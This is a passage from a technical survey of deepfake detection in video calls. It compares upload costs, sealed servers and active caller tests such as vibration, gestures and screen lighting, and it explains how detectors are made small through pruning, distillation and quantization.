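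Sending two face crops a second instead of the full video saves bandwidth only if the phone compresses them. An uncompressed crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte each for red, green and blue, takes 150,528 bytes. Sending two every second uses 2.4 megabits per second, more than the full video, which the codec has compressed. If the phone compresses each crop to a 25-kilobyte JPEG, the rate drops to 0.4 megabits per second.

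Suppose the phone divides the call into 600 two-second clips of 375 kilobytes each and sends the server only those it flags. If it wrongly flags 6.7% of a genuine caller's clips, it sends 40 of them. With the lower threshold, which flags 62%, it sends 372.

| What the phone sends | Average rate | Total for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 1.5 Mbit/s | 225 MB |
| Two uncompressed crops a second | 2.4 Mbit/s | 361 MB |
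| Two JPEG crops a second | 0.4 Mbit/s | 60 MB |
| Flagged clips, 6.7% of the call | 0.1 Mbit/s | 15 MB |
| Flagged clips, 62% of the call | 0.9 Mbit/s | 140 MB |

Screening saves a lot of data only if the small model rarely flags genuine callers. With the lower threshold, the phone would upload more than twice as much data as it would by skipping the screening and sending two JPEG crops a second throughout the call. Many calls might send nothing, while a genuine caller in bad light could trigger an upload for nearly every clip.

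Confirming a flagged clip on the server would delay the warning by about a second. On a connection that uploads 5 megabits per second, the clip takes 0.6 seconds to send. The full version of MoDA would process its 48 frames in about 0.4 seconds on the researchers' card. Collecting the clip takes two seconds, so the user could see a warning after roughly three seconds.

### Servers that their operator cannot read

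Even with good screening, the server receives some clips of people's faces, and many will show genuine callers whom the phone has wrongly flagged. Sealed server hardware is meant to process such data without giving the server's operator access to it. Apple introduced a system like this, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced Private AI Compute in 2025. Both companies built their systems for AI tasks too large for a phone.

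These systems rely on a check called remote attestation. When the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key protected inside the chip. The user's phone verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. If it matches one, the phone encrypts the data so that only a server running the approved software can decrypt it. The server computes the result in a protected environment, sends it back encrypted and deletes the data. The approved software has no function that lets administrators log in and view the data. Apple also records its server software in a public log and releases copies for outside researchers to inspect.

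The user still has to trust the hardware. A designer could leave a weakness in the chip or lose control of the signing keys, and Apple and Google each design important parts of the hardware that is supposed to keep them out. Someone with physical access to a server might also extract its secrets, as researchers have done with comparable protections on ordinary server processors. The approved software could contain a bug that leaks data, and a public log helps only if competent people examine its contents. The phone's software also has to carry out the check properly. Even so, this is stronger protection than an operator's promise to delete the video, because the operator would have to defeat the system to see the video.

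Deepfake detection would suit sealed hardware, since the server needs only a short clip and returns a single score. But it is unclear whether anyone uses sealed hardware for this purpose. Reality Defender's assurances in its Teams guide cover what the company stores, not what it can read. A sealed service that deleted every clip couldn't offer playback to a security team. Its developer also couldn't learn from the fakes that users encounter and would have to find new ones elsewhere, which would weaken one of the main arguments for using a server.

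## The case for testing the caller

Detectors on phones and servers both look for flaws that face-swap software leaves in the picture. Developers keep removing those flaws, so a detector trained on older fakes can do badly on new ones. Some researchers would rather make the caller do something that a live deepfake can't reproduce. *DF-Captcha* (2022) compared this to the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The receiver sends a suspicious caller a task that is easy for a person but very hard for the software, such as pressing on the nose or turning around. To prepare for every possible task, the fraudster would need training pictures of many actions. The test also works against recordings, such as the real webcam footage in the North Korean scheme.

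### Shaking the caller's phone

Xie and Luo's method, SFake, requires the caller only to keep still. The vibration motor in the caller's phone moves the camera by about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, which puts the picture slightly out of focus. Xie and Luo calculate that the extra blur is about a tenth as wide as a pixel on the camera's sensor, which is too little to notice but enough to soften sharp edges. Face-swap software can copy strong blur onto the false face, but not changes this slight. Only a genuine face should therefore soften and sharpen in time with the motor.

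The call app picks a vibration pattern at random, for example one-second cycles in which the motor runs half the time. It zooms in, focuses on the face and records four seconds of video, or 120 frames, while the phone vibrates. The software then finds the facial landmarks and selects squares, 50 pixels wide, where the edges are strongest. It avoids the eyes and eyebrows because a blink would disturb the measurement.

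For each frame, SFake calculates how much every pixel in a square differs from its neighbours, and then how widely those differences vary. Blur lowers this variance. With the pattern above, the variance on a genuine face should drop once every 30 frames. SFake filters out changes at frequencies that the vibration pattern doesn't contain, such as a slow shift in daylight. It passes the remaining 120 numbers to a neural network with only 3,630 weights, which classifies them as matching a genuine face or not. SFake does this for three squares and combines their results by voting.

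Xie and Luo recorded 15 people on eight phones and cut the recordings into 1,500 genuine clips. They made a fake version of every clip with each of five face-swap tools, then compared SFake with six passive detectors, which examine the picture without prompting the caller.

| Detector | Accuracy, from worst to best face-swap tool |
|---|---|
| SFake | 95.2–98.8% |
| SBI | 81.5–96.4% |
| Deepware | 74.2–92.8% |
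| CNN detection | 73.6–90.9% |
| LRNet | 68.1–89.2% |
| DefakeHop | 69.7–82.2% |
| Face artifacts | 57.4–80.2% |

SFake was trained on fakes from only one of the tools, DeepFaceLive, and still did well on the other four. This supports the idea that its signal comes from the camera and not from a particular tool's flaws. But its reported lead over the other detectors is probably exaggerated. Xie and Luo took ten four-second clips from each 20-second recording, so the clips overlap, and they chose the training clips at random. SFake was therefore probably tested on some of the footage it was trained on, and they mention no similar training for the other detectors.

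SFake used less than 450 megabytes of memory, about a tenth of what the others needed. It took 4.52 seconds to process a four-second clip, 56% of the time the fastest rival took. Deepware runs online, so it could not be measured. These figures come from a computer with an RTX 3060 graphics card, not a phone. If processing starts when the recording ends, the receiver waits about eight and a half seconds from the start of the recording.

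The caller's phone needs a camera that records at 1920 by 1080 pixels and can zoom in twofold. If the front camera can't, the caller has to use the rear one. In the main experiments the phone stood in a holder 20 centimetres from the face. When a person held the phone, accuracy fell to 58%, not far above guessing. Making the squares follow the outline of the face brought accuracy back to 92%.

Accuracy also fell sharply at lower resolutions, which are common in calls. Xie and Luo suggest running SFake locally when the network is poor, so that it works on the original video. But only the caller's phone has that video, and a fraudster controls that phone and could send back a false result. The phone also has to receive the vibration pattern, so modified software could read it and blur the finished fake to match, an attack that Xie and Luo did not test. Many fraudsters also run face swaps on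 a computer, which has no vibration motor. The app would have to refuse every caller on a laptop or let them all skip the test.

### Asking the caller to move

Gesture tests work on any device with a camera. For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people doing eight tasks, including turning the head, covering the face with a hand, poking a cheek and sticking out the tongue. They used three deepfake tools to make each person impersonate all the others. The collection holds 56,247 short videos. A face-swap model trained mainly on frontal pictures does worse when the head turns. A hand over the face can cause the software to misplace the face's edge, and the hand sometimes disappears behind the false face.

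Forty-three people rated videos from this collection, and their scores separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 88.6%. The tasks raised the "degradation" score by 25% for fakes made with DeepFaceLab, one of the more convincing tools, and by 12% for genuine videos, so they can also make a real person look slightly fake.

An automated scoring system reached an AUC of 80.1% on these videos, while two published passive detectors did little better than chance. The system measures how much a video differs from a genuine recording of the same person doing the same task. A receiver rarely has such a recording, so the figure overstates how well the system would work on a real call.

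Covering the face with a hand exposed the fakes best. To see whether a determined fraudster could adapt, Mittal and colleagues trained an improved DeepFaceLab model for about three weeks on more varied pictures and added a module to separate the face from objects in front of it. The new model handled several of the tasks much better, especially those that covered the face. To counter this, the researchers gave four tasks in a row, which raised the new model's degradation score to nearly 90%, compared with the 37% threshold that separated fakes from genuine videos in their main test. They give no matching figure for genuine callers, whose scores might also rise over four tasks.

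Fraudsters no longer need three weeks for this, because FaceFusion, a free face-swap program, has an optional mask that keeps hands and other objects in front of the false face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* reports a 2026 test of DeepFaceLive and of FaceFusion with the mask turned on. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions, 72 of them with a swapped face.

| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
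|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Changing expression | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Turning or leaning the head | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Covering part of the face | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Two actions at once | 93.2% | 86.7% |

Asking the caller to cover their face made FaceFusion harder to detect than asking them to do nothing. FaceFusion's mask is probably the reason, although the researchers did not test FaceFusion without it. The face swap in the Haotian AI demonstration also stayed intact when the nose was covered. A fixed list of gestures can go out of date, just as a passive detector can.

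Taken together, the gestures seem to help much more. Across both tools, the AUC was 87.8% for the two seconds when the volunteers held still and 98.8% for the average over all their gestures. But most sessions had six gestures, so the second score is based on more video. The gains for single types of gesture were small and, with six volunteers, could be due to chance. Some of the overall improvement may therefore come from watching the caller for longer. The study didn't include an equally long recording of people sitting still, which would have settled this.

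The complete system, which also checked that callers finished each task in time, missed two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. The software also took longer to accept each gesture from a fake, with a median of 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 for genuine callers. This difference includes the time spent swapping the face, so a faster graphics card would probably reduce it.

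*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposes harder tasks, such as folding a shirt, spilling water or bouncing an object, after early trials in which a live fake looked realistic as long as the face was turned to the camera. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to cloned voices. Few people would agree to spill water during a business meeting. The 25 participants in the GOTCHA survey were most willing to turn their head or cover their face with a hand, and least willing to stick out their tongue or shine a flash at themselves.

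Gesture and vibration tests both rely on the generated face failing when the physical scene changes. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) points out that a robot with a lifelike physical face would not fail in this way.

### Changing the light on the caller's face

A caller's screen usually lights up their face, and the receiver can influence what that screen shows. Shang and Wu, in *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment*, used this for a test that runs on the receiver's device. The receiver taps a bright or dark spot in their own camera picture. The camera adjusts its exposure, which darkens or brightens the receiver's video and changes the light from the caller's screen.

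Ten times a second, the software measures the average brightness of the outgoing video and the brightness of a small patch on the bridge of the caller's nose. It removes rapid fluctuations and compares when and how the two signals change. It needs examples only from genuine users to decide what counts as a match, so nobody has to collect fakes.

With ten volunteers and 15-second clips, the test accepted 92.5% of genuine callers and rejected 94.4% of fakes. Comparing the signals took less than 0.2 seconds per clip on a desktop computer, not counting the time needed to find the face. But the main results come from a 27-inch monitor. Acceptance of genuine callers fell to about 85% with a 13-inch laptop, and with a phone the test worked as well only when the face was about 10 centimetres from the screen. Strong room light lowered acceptance to about 80%.

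The fakes were also an easy case. Shang and Wu made them with a program that animates existing footage of the victim, so the face kept that footage's lighting. A face swap starts from the fraudster's own face, which the screen lights up, and some newer swappers are designed to preserve that lighting. Shang and Wu also considered a fraudster who reproduces the light perfectly but late, and found that the test rejected about 80% of such attempts when the delay was 1.3 seconds. InSwapper's delay is far shorter, so a swapper that fast would probably pass if it also preserved the lighting.

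Another problem is that many webcams adjust their exposure automatically, which can cancel out a change in brightness. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, also use the screen as a controllable light source. Choi, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, say their method varies the colour instead, which automatic exposure doesn't affect.

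The screen also leaves a reflection in the caller's eyes. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, display a simple shape, such as a diamond, on a white background and look for its reflection in the cornea. On Zoom, they found it in the eyes of two real users, while the deepfakes showed almost no match. The users sat only 30 centimetres from the camera, where the researchers' formula gives a reflection of about 16 by 16 pixels. At 60 centimetres, the formula gives about 4 by 4 pixels, too few to make out much of a shape. The software needed four seconds for each frame.

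Choi and colleagues object that flashing patterns interrupt a meeting and warn the fraudster, so they tried using the light from ordinary shared slides instead. Their accuracy was 70%, compared with 58% for always giving the same answer, even though they trained a separate model for each of four people on about 30 minutes of video. They simulated fakes by pairing genuine faces with the wrong screen content, so the result is weak evidence about actual face swaps. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes another check that needs no flashing. It compares where the caller seems to be looking with what is on the caller's screen.

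Light tests can also reveal information about genuine callers. Experiments in *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) show that reflections on a face carry information about what is on that person's screen. Software that measures these reflections closely to check whether a face is real could pick up that information too.

### Checking the phone instead of the face

Google's fake call detection checks whether a call that seems to come from a saved contact really comes from that contact's phone, without analyzing any picture or sound. It covers ordinary phone calls, not video calls. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) announced the feature in June 2026, starting with Google's Pixel phones.

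Suppose a phone shows an incoming call from "Mom". If she is really calling, her phone simultaneously sends a silent, end-to-end encrypted confirmation over RCS, a text messaging standard. If a scammer has faked her number, no confirmation arrives. The receiving phone then queries her actual phone, and if that phone replies that it isn't making a call, the receiver sees a warning to hang up.

Even a perfect clone of her voice can't make her phone send the confirmation. Phone networks authenticate callers with their own system, STIR/SHAKEN, but SecurityBrief notes that it doesn't always protect people when scammers use internet-based calling tools or impersonate a saved contact.

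A confirmation proves that the contact's phone is making the call but not who is holding it, so a thief with the unlocked phone would pass. The check can't help with a fake bank official or job applicant calling from an unknown number, because there is no saved contact to check against. Both people also need Android phones with Google's apps for calls, messages and contacts. If the real contact's phone is switched off, it can't reply that it isn't calling, so the receiver may see no warning.

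Other companies could build a similar check into video calls, since RCS is an open standard. The check would expose a fraudster who uses a new account with a finance chief's name and photograph, if the employee had saved the chief's real account. A fraudster who had taken over the chief's account or device would still pass, because the confirmation would be genuine.

*A-Live* (2026) also does not use the picture, but it tries to detect whether a person is present from tiny muscle movements picked up by the phone's motion sensors. It reports an accuracy of over 99.5%, and its tests included automated attacks on 101 phone and tablet models. In a video call, however, the sensor readings would come from the caller's phone. Shang and Wu criticised an earlier sensor-based system for this reason, because an attacker can fake the data or send a false result.

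### What the tests need from the other side

| Method | Computing | Needed from the caller | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration (SFake) | 4.5 seconds per four-second clip on a computer | A suitable phone, held still, that the app can control | High-resolution video of the face |
| Gestures | None if the receiver judges by eye; a server with a graphics card in the 2026 test | Following instructions, for up to a minute | Video of the face and hands, uploaded if a server checks it |
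| Screen light | 0.2 seconds per 15-second clip, plus finding the face | A large screen and moderate room light | No extra video, but possibly hints of what is on the caller's screen |
| Google's phone check | A few short messages | The same Google apps and a saved contact | Whether the contact's phone is making a call; no picture or sound |
| Passive detector on the receiver's device | A neural network running on the video | Nothing | Nothing leaves the device |

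Supporters of passive detectors can point to the last row. Honor's check works whatever phone the caller has, and the caller doesn't need to know about it. For a gesture test, an employee has to ask someone who looks like the chief financial officer to turn sideways and cover his mouth, and many employees wouldn't dare. A fraudster can also refuse, blame the connection or switch off the camera. Genuine callers do these things too, so a refusal proves little. The receiver also has to be suspicious enough to ask, whereas a passive detector can run on a call that seems normal.

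The two approaches overlap. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* took its scores from UCF, a passive detector, without retraining it. The gestures only changed the frames that UCF analysed. A phone could therefore run a passive detector throughout the call and suggest a gesture when the score rises. Most genuine callers would never have to perform one, but a fraudster would also avoid the test if the detector missed the fake.

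## How a detector is made small and what accuracy that costs

A phone can run a passive detector throughout a call only if the detector leaves enough memory and computing power for the call. Engineers can design a small network from the start, or train a large one and then shrink it. Accuracy usually falls either way, but how much varies widely between studies.

### MesoNet, an early small detector

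*MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first small networks for detecting deepfakes. The researchers started with complex networks and simplified them as far as they could without worsening the results. Compression removes the finest noise in a video, and people who look at a whole face often can't tell a fake from a genuine one. The researchers therefore targeted medium-scale, or "mesoscopic", details, such as the sharpness of an eye, which gave the network its name.

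The main version, Meso-4, takes a colour crop of 256 by 256 pixels. A copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has four convolutional layers. After each one, the network shrinks the layer's output by pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small square. The last two layers are fully connected, meaning every unit uses every number from the layer before.

| Layer | Output after pooling | Parameters | MACs |
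|---|---|---|---|
| 8 filters, 3 × 3 | 8 maps of 128 × 128 | 240 | 14.2 million |
| 8 filters, 5 × 5 | 8 maps of 64 × 64 | 1,624 | 26.2 million |
| 16 filters, 5 × 5 | 16 maps of 32 × 32 | 3,248 | 13.1 million |
| 16 filters, 5 × 5 | 16 maps of 8 × 8 | 6,448 | 6.6 million |
| 16 fully connected units | 16 numbers | 16,400 | 16,384 |
| 1 output unit | 1 score | 17 | 16 |

The network has 27,977 parameters, which take up about 112 kilobytes at four bytes each, and performs 60 million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per frame. The 16 fully connected units account for more than half of the parameters but almost none of the computation. Each position in the last feature maps depends on a patch of at most 90 by 90 pixels, about a third of the crop's width, so no single filter covers the whole face.

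Meso-4 correctly classified 89.1% of single frames from fakes that Afchar and colleagues collected from the internet, and 96.9% of videos after averaging over frames. They found that sharp eyes, noses and mouths pushed the network's score towards genuine, while a smooth face in front of a sharp background pushed it towards fake. The face-swapping software of the time reduced each face to 1,024 numbers before redrawing it, which blurred the details.

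### Cheaper convolutions

An ordinary convolutional layer filters its input maps for local patterns and combines the results in a single step. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) split this step in two to make networks for phones. Their networks use depthwise separable convolution, which first applies one small filter to each map, then uses one-by-one filters to combine the results at each position without using neighbouring positions.

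Suppose a layer has M input maps, N output maps, filters of K by K and P positions. The costs in MACs are:

- ordinary convolution: K² × M × N × P
- depthwise separable convolution: K² × M × P + M × N × P

A separable convolution takes 1/N + 1/K² times as much computation as an ordinary one, where N is the number of output maps and K is the filter width. With three-by-three filters, the reduction approaches ninefold as N grows.

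For a layer with 128 input maps, 128 output maps and 28 × 28 = 784 positions, an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution needs 9 × 128 × 128 × 784 = 115.6 million MACs. The separable version needs 13.7 million, or 8.4 times fewer: 0.9 million for the small filters and 12.8 million for the mixing.

The separable layer saves computation but loses some accuracy. The ordinary layer has a separate three-by-three filter for every pair of input and output maps, 16,384 in total, while the separable layer has only 128, which all its output maps share. Howard and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects. Their network reached 71.7% accuracy with ordinary convolutions, using 4,866 million MACs, and 70.6% with separable ones, using 569 million.

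Making the network narrower reduced accuracy more, to 63.7% with half as many feature maps in every layer and to 50.6% with a quarter as many. Depthwise separable convolution therefore doesn't in itself make a detector weak. Xception uses it too, but has about 21 million parameters to MobileNet's 4.2 million.

Later versions, such as *MobileNetV2* (2018), kept this kind of convolution. MobileNetV3 came from an automated search for networks that run quickly on phone processors. For that reason, *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* uses the small version of MobileNetV3 to test a method on a network with little capacity.

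Sidnal, Kekare and colleagues, in *Efficient DeepFake Image Classification Using Lightweight MobileNetV4-Small Architecture*, trained MobileNetV4-Small, a newer member of the family, on about 140,000 face images derived from OpenForensics, a collection of genuine and altered pictures. It classified 89.8% of the test images correctly. They compare this with results for other small networks, but those were tested on different collections, so the comparison doesn't show which network is better. Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used the same image set, which allows a fairer comparison. Their Xception reached 96.2%, and a plain five-layer CNN with only 300,000 parameters reached 91.4%.

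The plain CNN's result suggests that training matters at least as much as a modern design. Sidnal and colleagues' precision and recall are consistent with their accuracy only if they counted genuine images as the positive class. In that case, their detector wrongly flagged about 12.5% of genuine faces. They do not report how fast it runs on a phone.

### Smaller pictures lose fine traces

Shrinking the input is the simplest way to save computation, because the computation in a convolution is proportional to the number of positions where the filter is applied. Howard and colleagues reduced MobileNet's input from 224 by 224 pixels to 128 by 128, which cut the multiply-accumulate operations from 569 million to 186 million. The number of parameters stayed the same, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.6% to 64.4%.

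Shrinking a picture may erase the traces of a face swap, even when larger things in it, such as a dog, are still recognisable. *A Novel Unified Approach to Deepfake Detection* (2026) compares genuine and fake versions of faces and finds that they differ most along narrow seams and other sharp transitions. Suppose four neighbouring pixels across such a region have brightness values of 100, 130, 100 and 130. If the software halves the width by averaging pairs, both resulting pixels have a value of 115, and no later layer can recover the original pattern.

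Using smaller pictures can make a detector much less accurate. *Adaptive Gated Deepfake Detection for Low-Resolution and Resource-Constrained Environments* describes AdaGate-DF, a single detector trained on several picture sizes. On Celeb-DF, a collection of genuine and face-swapped videos of celebrities, its AUC was 89.5% at 128 by 128 pixels, 93.7% at 224 by 224 and 97.1% at 384 by 384, which is nine times as many pixels as the smallest size. All three figures may be too high because frames from the same video may have been used in both training and testing. The paper describes preventing this for another collection but not for Celeb-DF.

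AdaGate-DF instead saves computation by letting clear pictures leave the detector after a few layers and sending only poor ones through all of them. A small extra network estimates the quality of each picture from signs such as blur and compression. This works well for a mixture of good and bad images, but on a weak connection nearly every frame of a call would be poor, and the phone would have to run the full network almost all the time.

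#### SFMFNet

*A Spatial-Frequency Aware Multi-Scale Fusion Network for Real-Time Deepfake Detection* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SFMFNet, a small network designed to keep fine traces as its feature maps shrink. It uses a Haar wavelet transform, which turns each two-by-two block of values into an average and horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. For a block with 100 in the left column and 130 in the right, the average is 115 and the horizontal difference is 30, so the smaller map still has a record of the edge.

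SFMFNet combines these differences with information about position to calculate a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for every place in the map. It multiplies the values there by one plus the gate, so suspicious places can count up to twice as much. It also blurs a map slightly before shrinking it, because dropping every second value without blurring can turn fine texture into false patterns.

The last step compares fine details with the network's broader description of the face. Comparing every position with every other would take a lot of computation, so SFMFNet first averages the maps into a small grid of regions. The comparison adds less than 1% to the computation and raises the AUC on Celeb-DF v2 from 78.3% to 81.1%. The AUC is 74.3% without the wavelet gate and 77.1% with ordinary instead of blurred pooling.

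Lv and colleagues trained their detector on FaceForensics++, which contains 1,000 genuine videos and fakes made from them with several techniques, and tested it on five other datasets. The operation counts they report for standard networks such as ResNet-18 match the usual counts of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs).

| Detector | MACs per frame | Parameters | AUC on FaceForensics++ | Average AUC on the five others |
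|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFMFNet | 1.27 billion | 6.6 million | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.37 billion | 11.7 million | 98.1% | 76.4% |
| Xception | 5.98 billion | 20.8 million | 96.4% | 78.7% |
| UCF | 10.53 billion | 47.6 million | 97.1% | 79.8% |

SFMFNet recognised unfamiliar fakes best and used the least computation, so a small detector doesn't have to be worse at this than a large one. But other researchers need to repeat the result, because the paper has at least one inconsistency. It gives GoogLeNet, another network in the comparison, an AUC of 98.1% on FaceForensics++ in one table and 83.2% in another. Lv and colleagues also ran everything on V100 data-centre graphics processors and measured no latency. A count of MACs doesn't show how quickly a phone would perform the wavelet transform or the comparison between layers.

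### Removing weights

A developer who already has an accurate large detector can prune it, which means removing the parts that seem to contribute least. Al Amin and colleagues did this gradually. They trained a network, set the fifth of its weights closest to zero to exactly zero, trained it again, and repeated this until 80% were gone. Their table of results on the OpenForensics images would look like this:

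| Network | Parameters before pruning | Accuracy before | Accuracy with 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | about 21 million | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Five-layer CNN | 300,000 | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| MesoNet | 15,000 | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The large networks lost almost no accuracy when pruned, which suggests that most of their weights were redundant. MesoNet had few weights to spare, and Al Amin and colleagues used a version with only about half the original's parameters. They describe its 56.2% accuracy after pruning as about 90% of its accuracy before pruning. But guessing would give about 50% on these images, so pruning removed about half of MesoNet's advantage over guessing.

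Even in large networks, pruning could do damage that the accuracy results don't show, as Al Amin and colleagues acknowledge. Weights that respond to rare patterns tend to be small, so pruning is more likely to remove them. If only 1% of fakes are detectable by a particular trace, a detector could stop recognising that trace and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy on a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos. A fraudster using the tool that leaves this trace would then evade the detector every time.

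Pruning single weights also doesn't necessarily make a detector faster. It leaves zeros scattered through the network, while processors are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Howard and colleagues note that calculations with scattered zeros are usually no faster until nearly all the weights are zero. Structured pruning avoids this by removing whole filters. Removing 64 of the 128 filters in an ordinary layer halves the MACs in that layer, and also in the next one, because it receives half as many maps.

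Removing whole filters, called structured pruning, is riskier because each filter contains useful weights along with useless ones. Doloriel, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking*, prepare a detector for this during training. They separate each picture into frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, delete some at random and turn the rest back into a picture. Because any frequency might be missing, the detector has to learn several kinds of evidence. They found that detectors trained this way kept their performance after structured pruning. They tested the method on still images from many generators, so its performance on compressed video calls remains unproven.

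Developers can also remove a network's later layers. The mobile version of the detector in *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* was made this way and lost 21 points of AUC.

Pruning can even improve results on unfamiliar fakes. *Task-Aware Joint Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) removes 75% of a speech detector's weights while training it to imitate the original. On ASVspoof5, a collection not used in training, the equal error rate fell from 19.9% to 17.8%. On another collection, FoR, it fell from 14.9% to 10.5%. The paper attributes this to a smaller network having less room to memorise peculiarities of its training data. However, the smaller model also seems to have learned from an additional collection during the imitation stage, which may account for some of the gain. The browser plug-in for detecting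 fake speech also became more accurate when its developers shortened its model.

### Training a small network to imitate a large one

This imitation is called distillation. A large network, the teacher, helps to train a small one, the student. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), a survey, gives the quantity that training tries to minimise as:

L = L_CE + λ × L_KD

The term L_CE measures how far the student's score is from the correct label, and L_KD measures how far it is from the teacher's score. λ sets how much weight the teacher's score gets. Suppose two training pictures are fakes, so both have the label 1. The teacher gives 0.98 to one with an obvious seam and 0.65 to one with a faint mismatch in colour. The teacher's scores add information that the labels lack, namely that the second picture is harder to classify. In some versions, the student is also trained to match the teacher's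 internal maps, which can help it learn where in the picture the evidence lies.

The survey's examples from other fields are encouraging. In one, a small network learned from four large ones to recognise leaf diseases with 98.5% accuracy, which fell to 97.5% when its developers also reduced its weights to 8 bits. These results may not carry over to deepfakes, because the traces of a good face swap may be harder to see than spots on a leaf. A small "student" network can also copy the mistakes of its larger "teacher". If the teacher often classifies badly lit real faces as fake, the student probably will too.

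### Storing weights with fewer bits

Pruning and distillation reduce the number of weights, while quantization reduces the memory each one takes. Networks usually store a weight in 32 bits. Using 8 bits instead cuts the memory to a quarter, and using 4 bits cuts it to an eighth. Phone chips can also multiply small whole numbers using less energy than for 32-bit floating-point numbers.

*DeFakeQ* gives the standard formulas. To store a weight w with k bits, the software calculates a whole number q, and later turns it back into an approximate weight w′:

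q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2ᵏ − 1)

w′ = s × (q − z)

Here s is the step between neighbouring values the software can store, and z is the whole number that represents zero. The clamp replaces any result outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range.

Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and one of them is 0.02. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, so the step between them is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Dividing 0.02 by the step gives 5.1, which rounds to 5, and the recovered weight is 0.0196. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, and the step is 1/15, or about 0.067. Dividing 0.02 by this step gives 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the recovered weight is 0. The same happens to every other weight between about −0.033 and 0.033.

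Losing one weight rarely matters, but many small weights together may respond to a faint pattern, such as a slight change of texture along the jaw. The software usually quantizes the numbers that pass between layers too, and this rounding adds small errors. A detector that relies on faint traces can therefore lose more accuracy than a network that recognises dogs.

### DeFakeQ

*DeFakeQ*, from researchers in Singapore and Shanghai, describes a quantization method for deepfake detectors. The method adjusts an already trained detector using only 256 pictures from FaceForensics++, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the full training. It gives more bits to the layers that seem to matter most, then tunes the quantized network to behave like the original.

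#### Dividing the bits between layers

The software first passes the 256 pictures through the original detector and measures how strong the numbers are in each input channel, which is one of the maps that a layer receives. It then multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its channel. A weight of 0.1 on a channel with a strength of 2 scores 0.2, while a larger weight of 0.4 on a channel with a strength of 0.1 scores only 0.04. The layer's importance, S, is the average of these scores over all its weights.

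The software then chooses the number of bits b for each layer to minimise the sum of S × 2⁻ᵇ over all layers, while keeping the average number of bits within a budget. Larger layers count for more in this average. The factor 2⁻ᵇ reflects the assumption that the rounding error halves with every extra bit.

For example, two layers of equal size might have importances of 8 and 1 and a budget of 6 bits on average. If both get 6 bits, the total is 8/64 + 1/64 = 0.14. If the important layer gets 8 bits and the other gets 4, the total falls to 8/256 + 1/16 = 0.09. Giving the important layer 4 bits and the other 8 raises it to 0.50. In practice, a network has too many combinations to try one by one, so the software treats the bit counts as continuous numbers and improves them step by step, with a penalty for going over the budget.

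#### Restoring channels during tuning

Even a layer that matters little overall may contain a few channels that carry traces of forgery. During tuning, the software restores a few randomly chosen channels in each block of layers to full precision. The output of the resulting mixed-precision network is closer to the original detector's.

The software compares the outputs of the original, quantized and mixed networks for the same picture. It adjusts the quantized network to make these outputs more similar to each other and to keep them different from the outputs for other pictures. The comparison depends mostly on the quantized network's output at first and mostly on the mixed network's by the end. In a separate part of the tuning, the software rounds each weight up or down so that the block's output changes as little as possible.

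Choosing which channels to restore at random works better than always restoring the same ones. On DFD, a collection of fakes released by Google, the large general-purpose network ViT-Base had an AUC of 71.5% with a fixed choice and 78.1% with a random one. Random choice probably helps because it keeps the quantized network from depending on particular channels being precise.

Both parts of the method improve accuracy. With plain quantization, ViT-Base had an AUC of only 54.9% on DFD. Allocating bits by importance raised it to 62.4%, restoring channels alone raised it to 64.4%, and doing both raised it to 78.1%.

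#### How much accuracy the detectors lost

The researchers tested the method on 11 networks. Seven are transformers, which compare patches of a picture with each other instead of sliding filters over it. These include several sizes each of ViT and DeiT. Two of the 11, UCF and LSDA, are specialised deepfake detectors. All the networks were trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset, and the results below are from tests on another dataset, Celeb-DF v2.

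| Network | Size before | Size after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 23.7 MB | 2.2 MB | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| ViT-Small | 84.1 MB | 8.2 MB | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| UCF | 91.6 MB | 9.1 MB | 75.3% | 69.3% |
| LSDA | 253.2 MB | 26.6 MB | 83.0% | 75.3% |
| ViT-Base | 330.2 MB | 31.2 MB | 81.9% | 74.7% |

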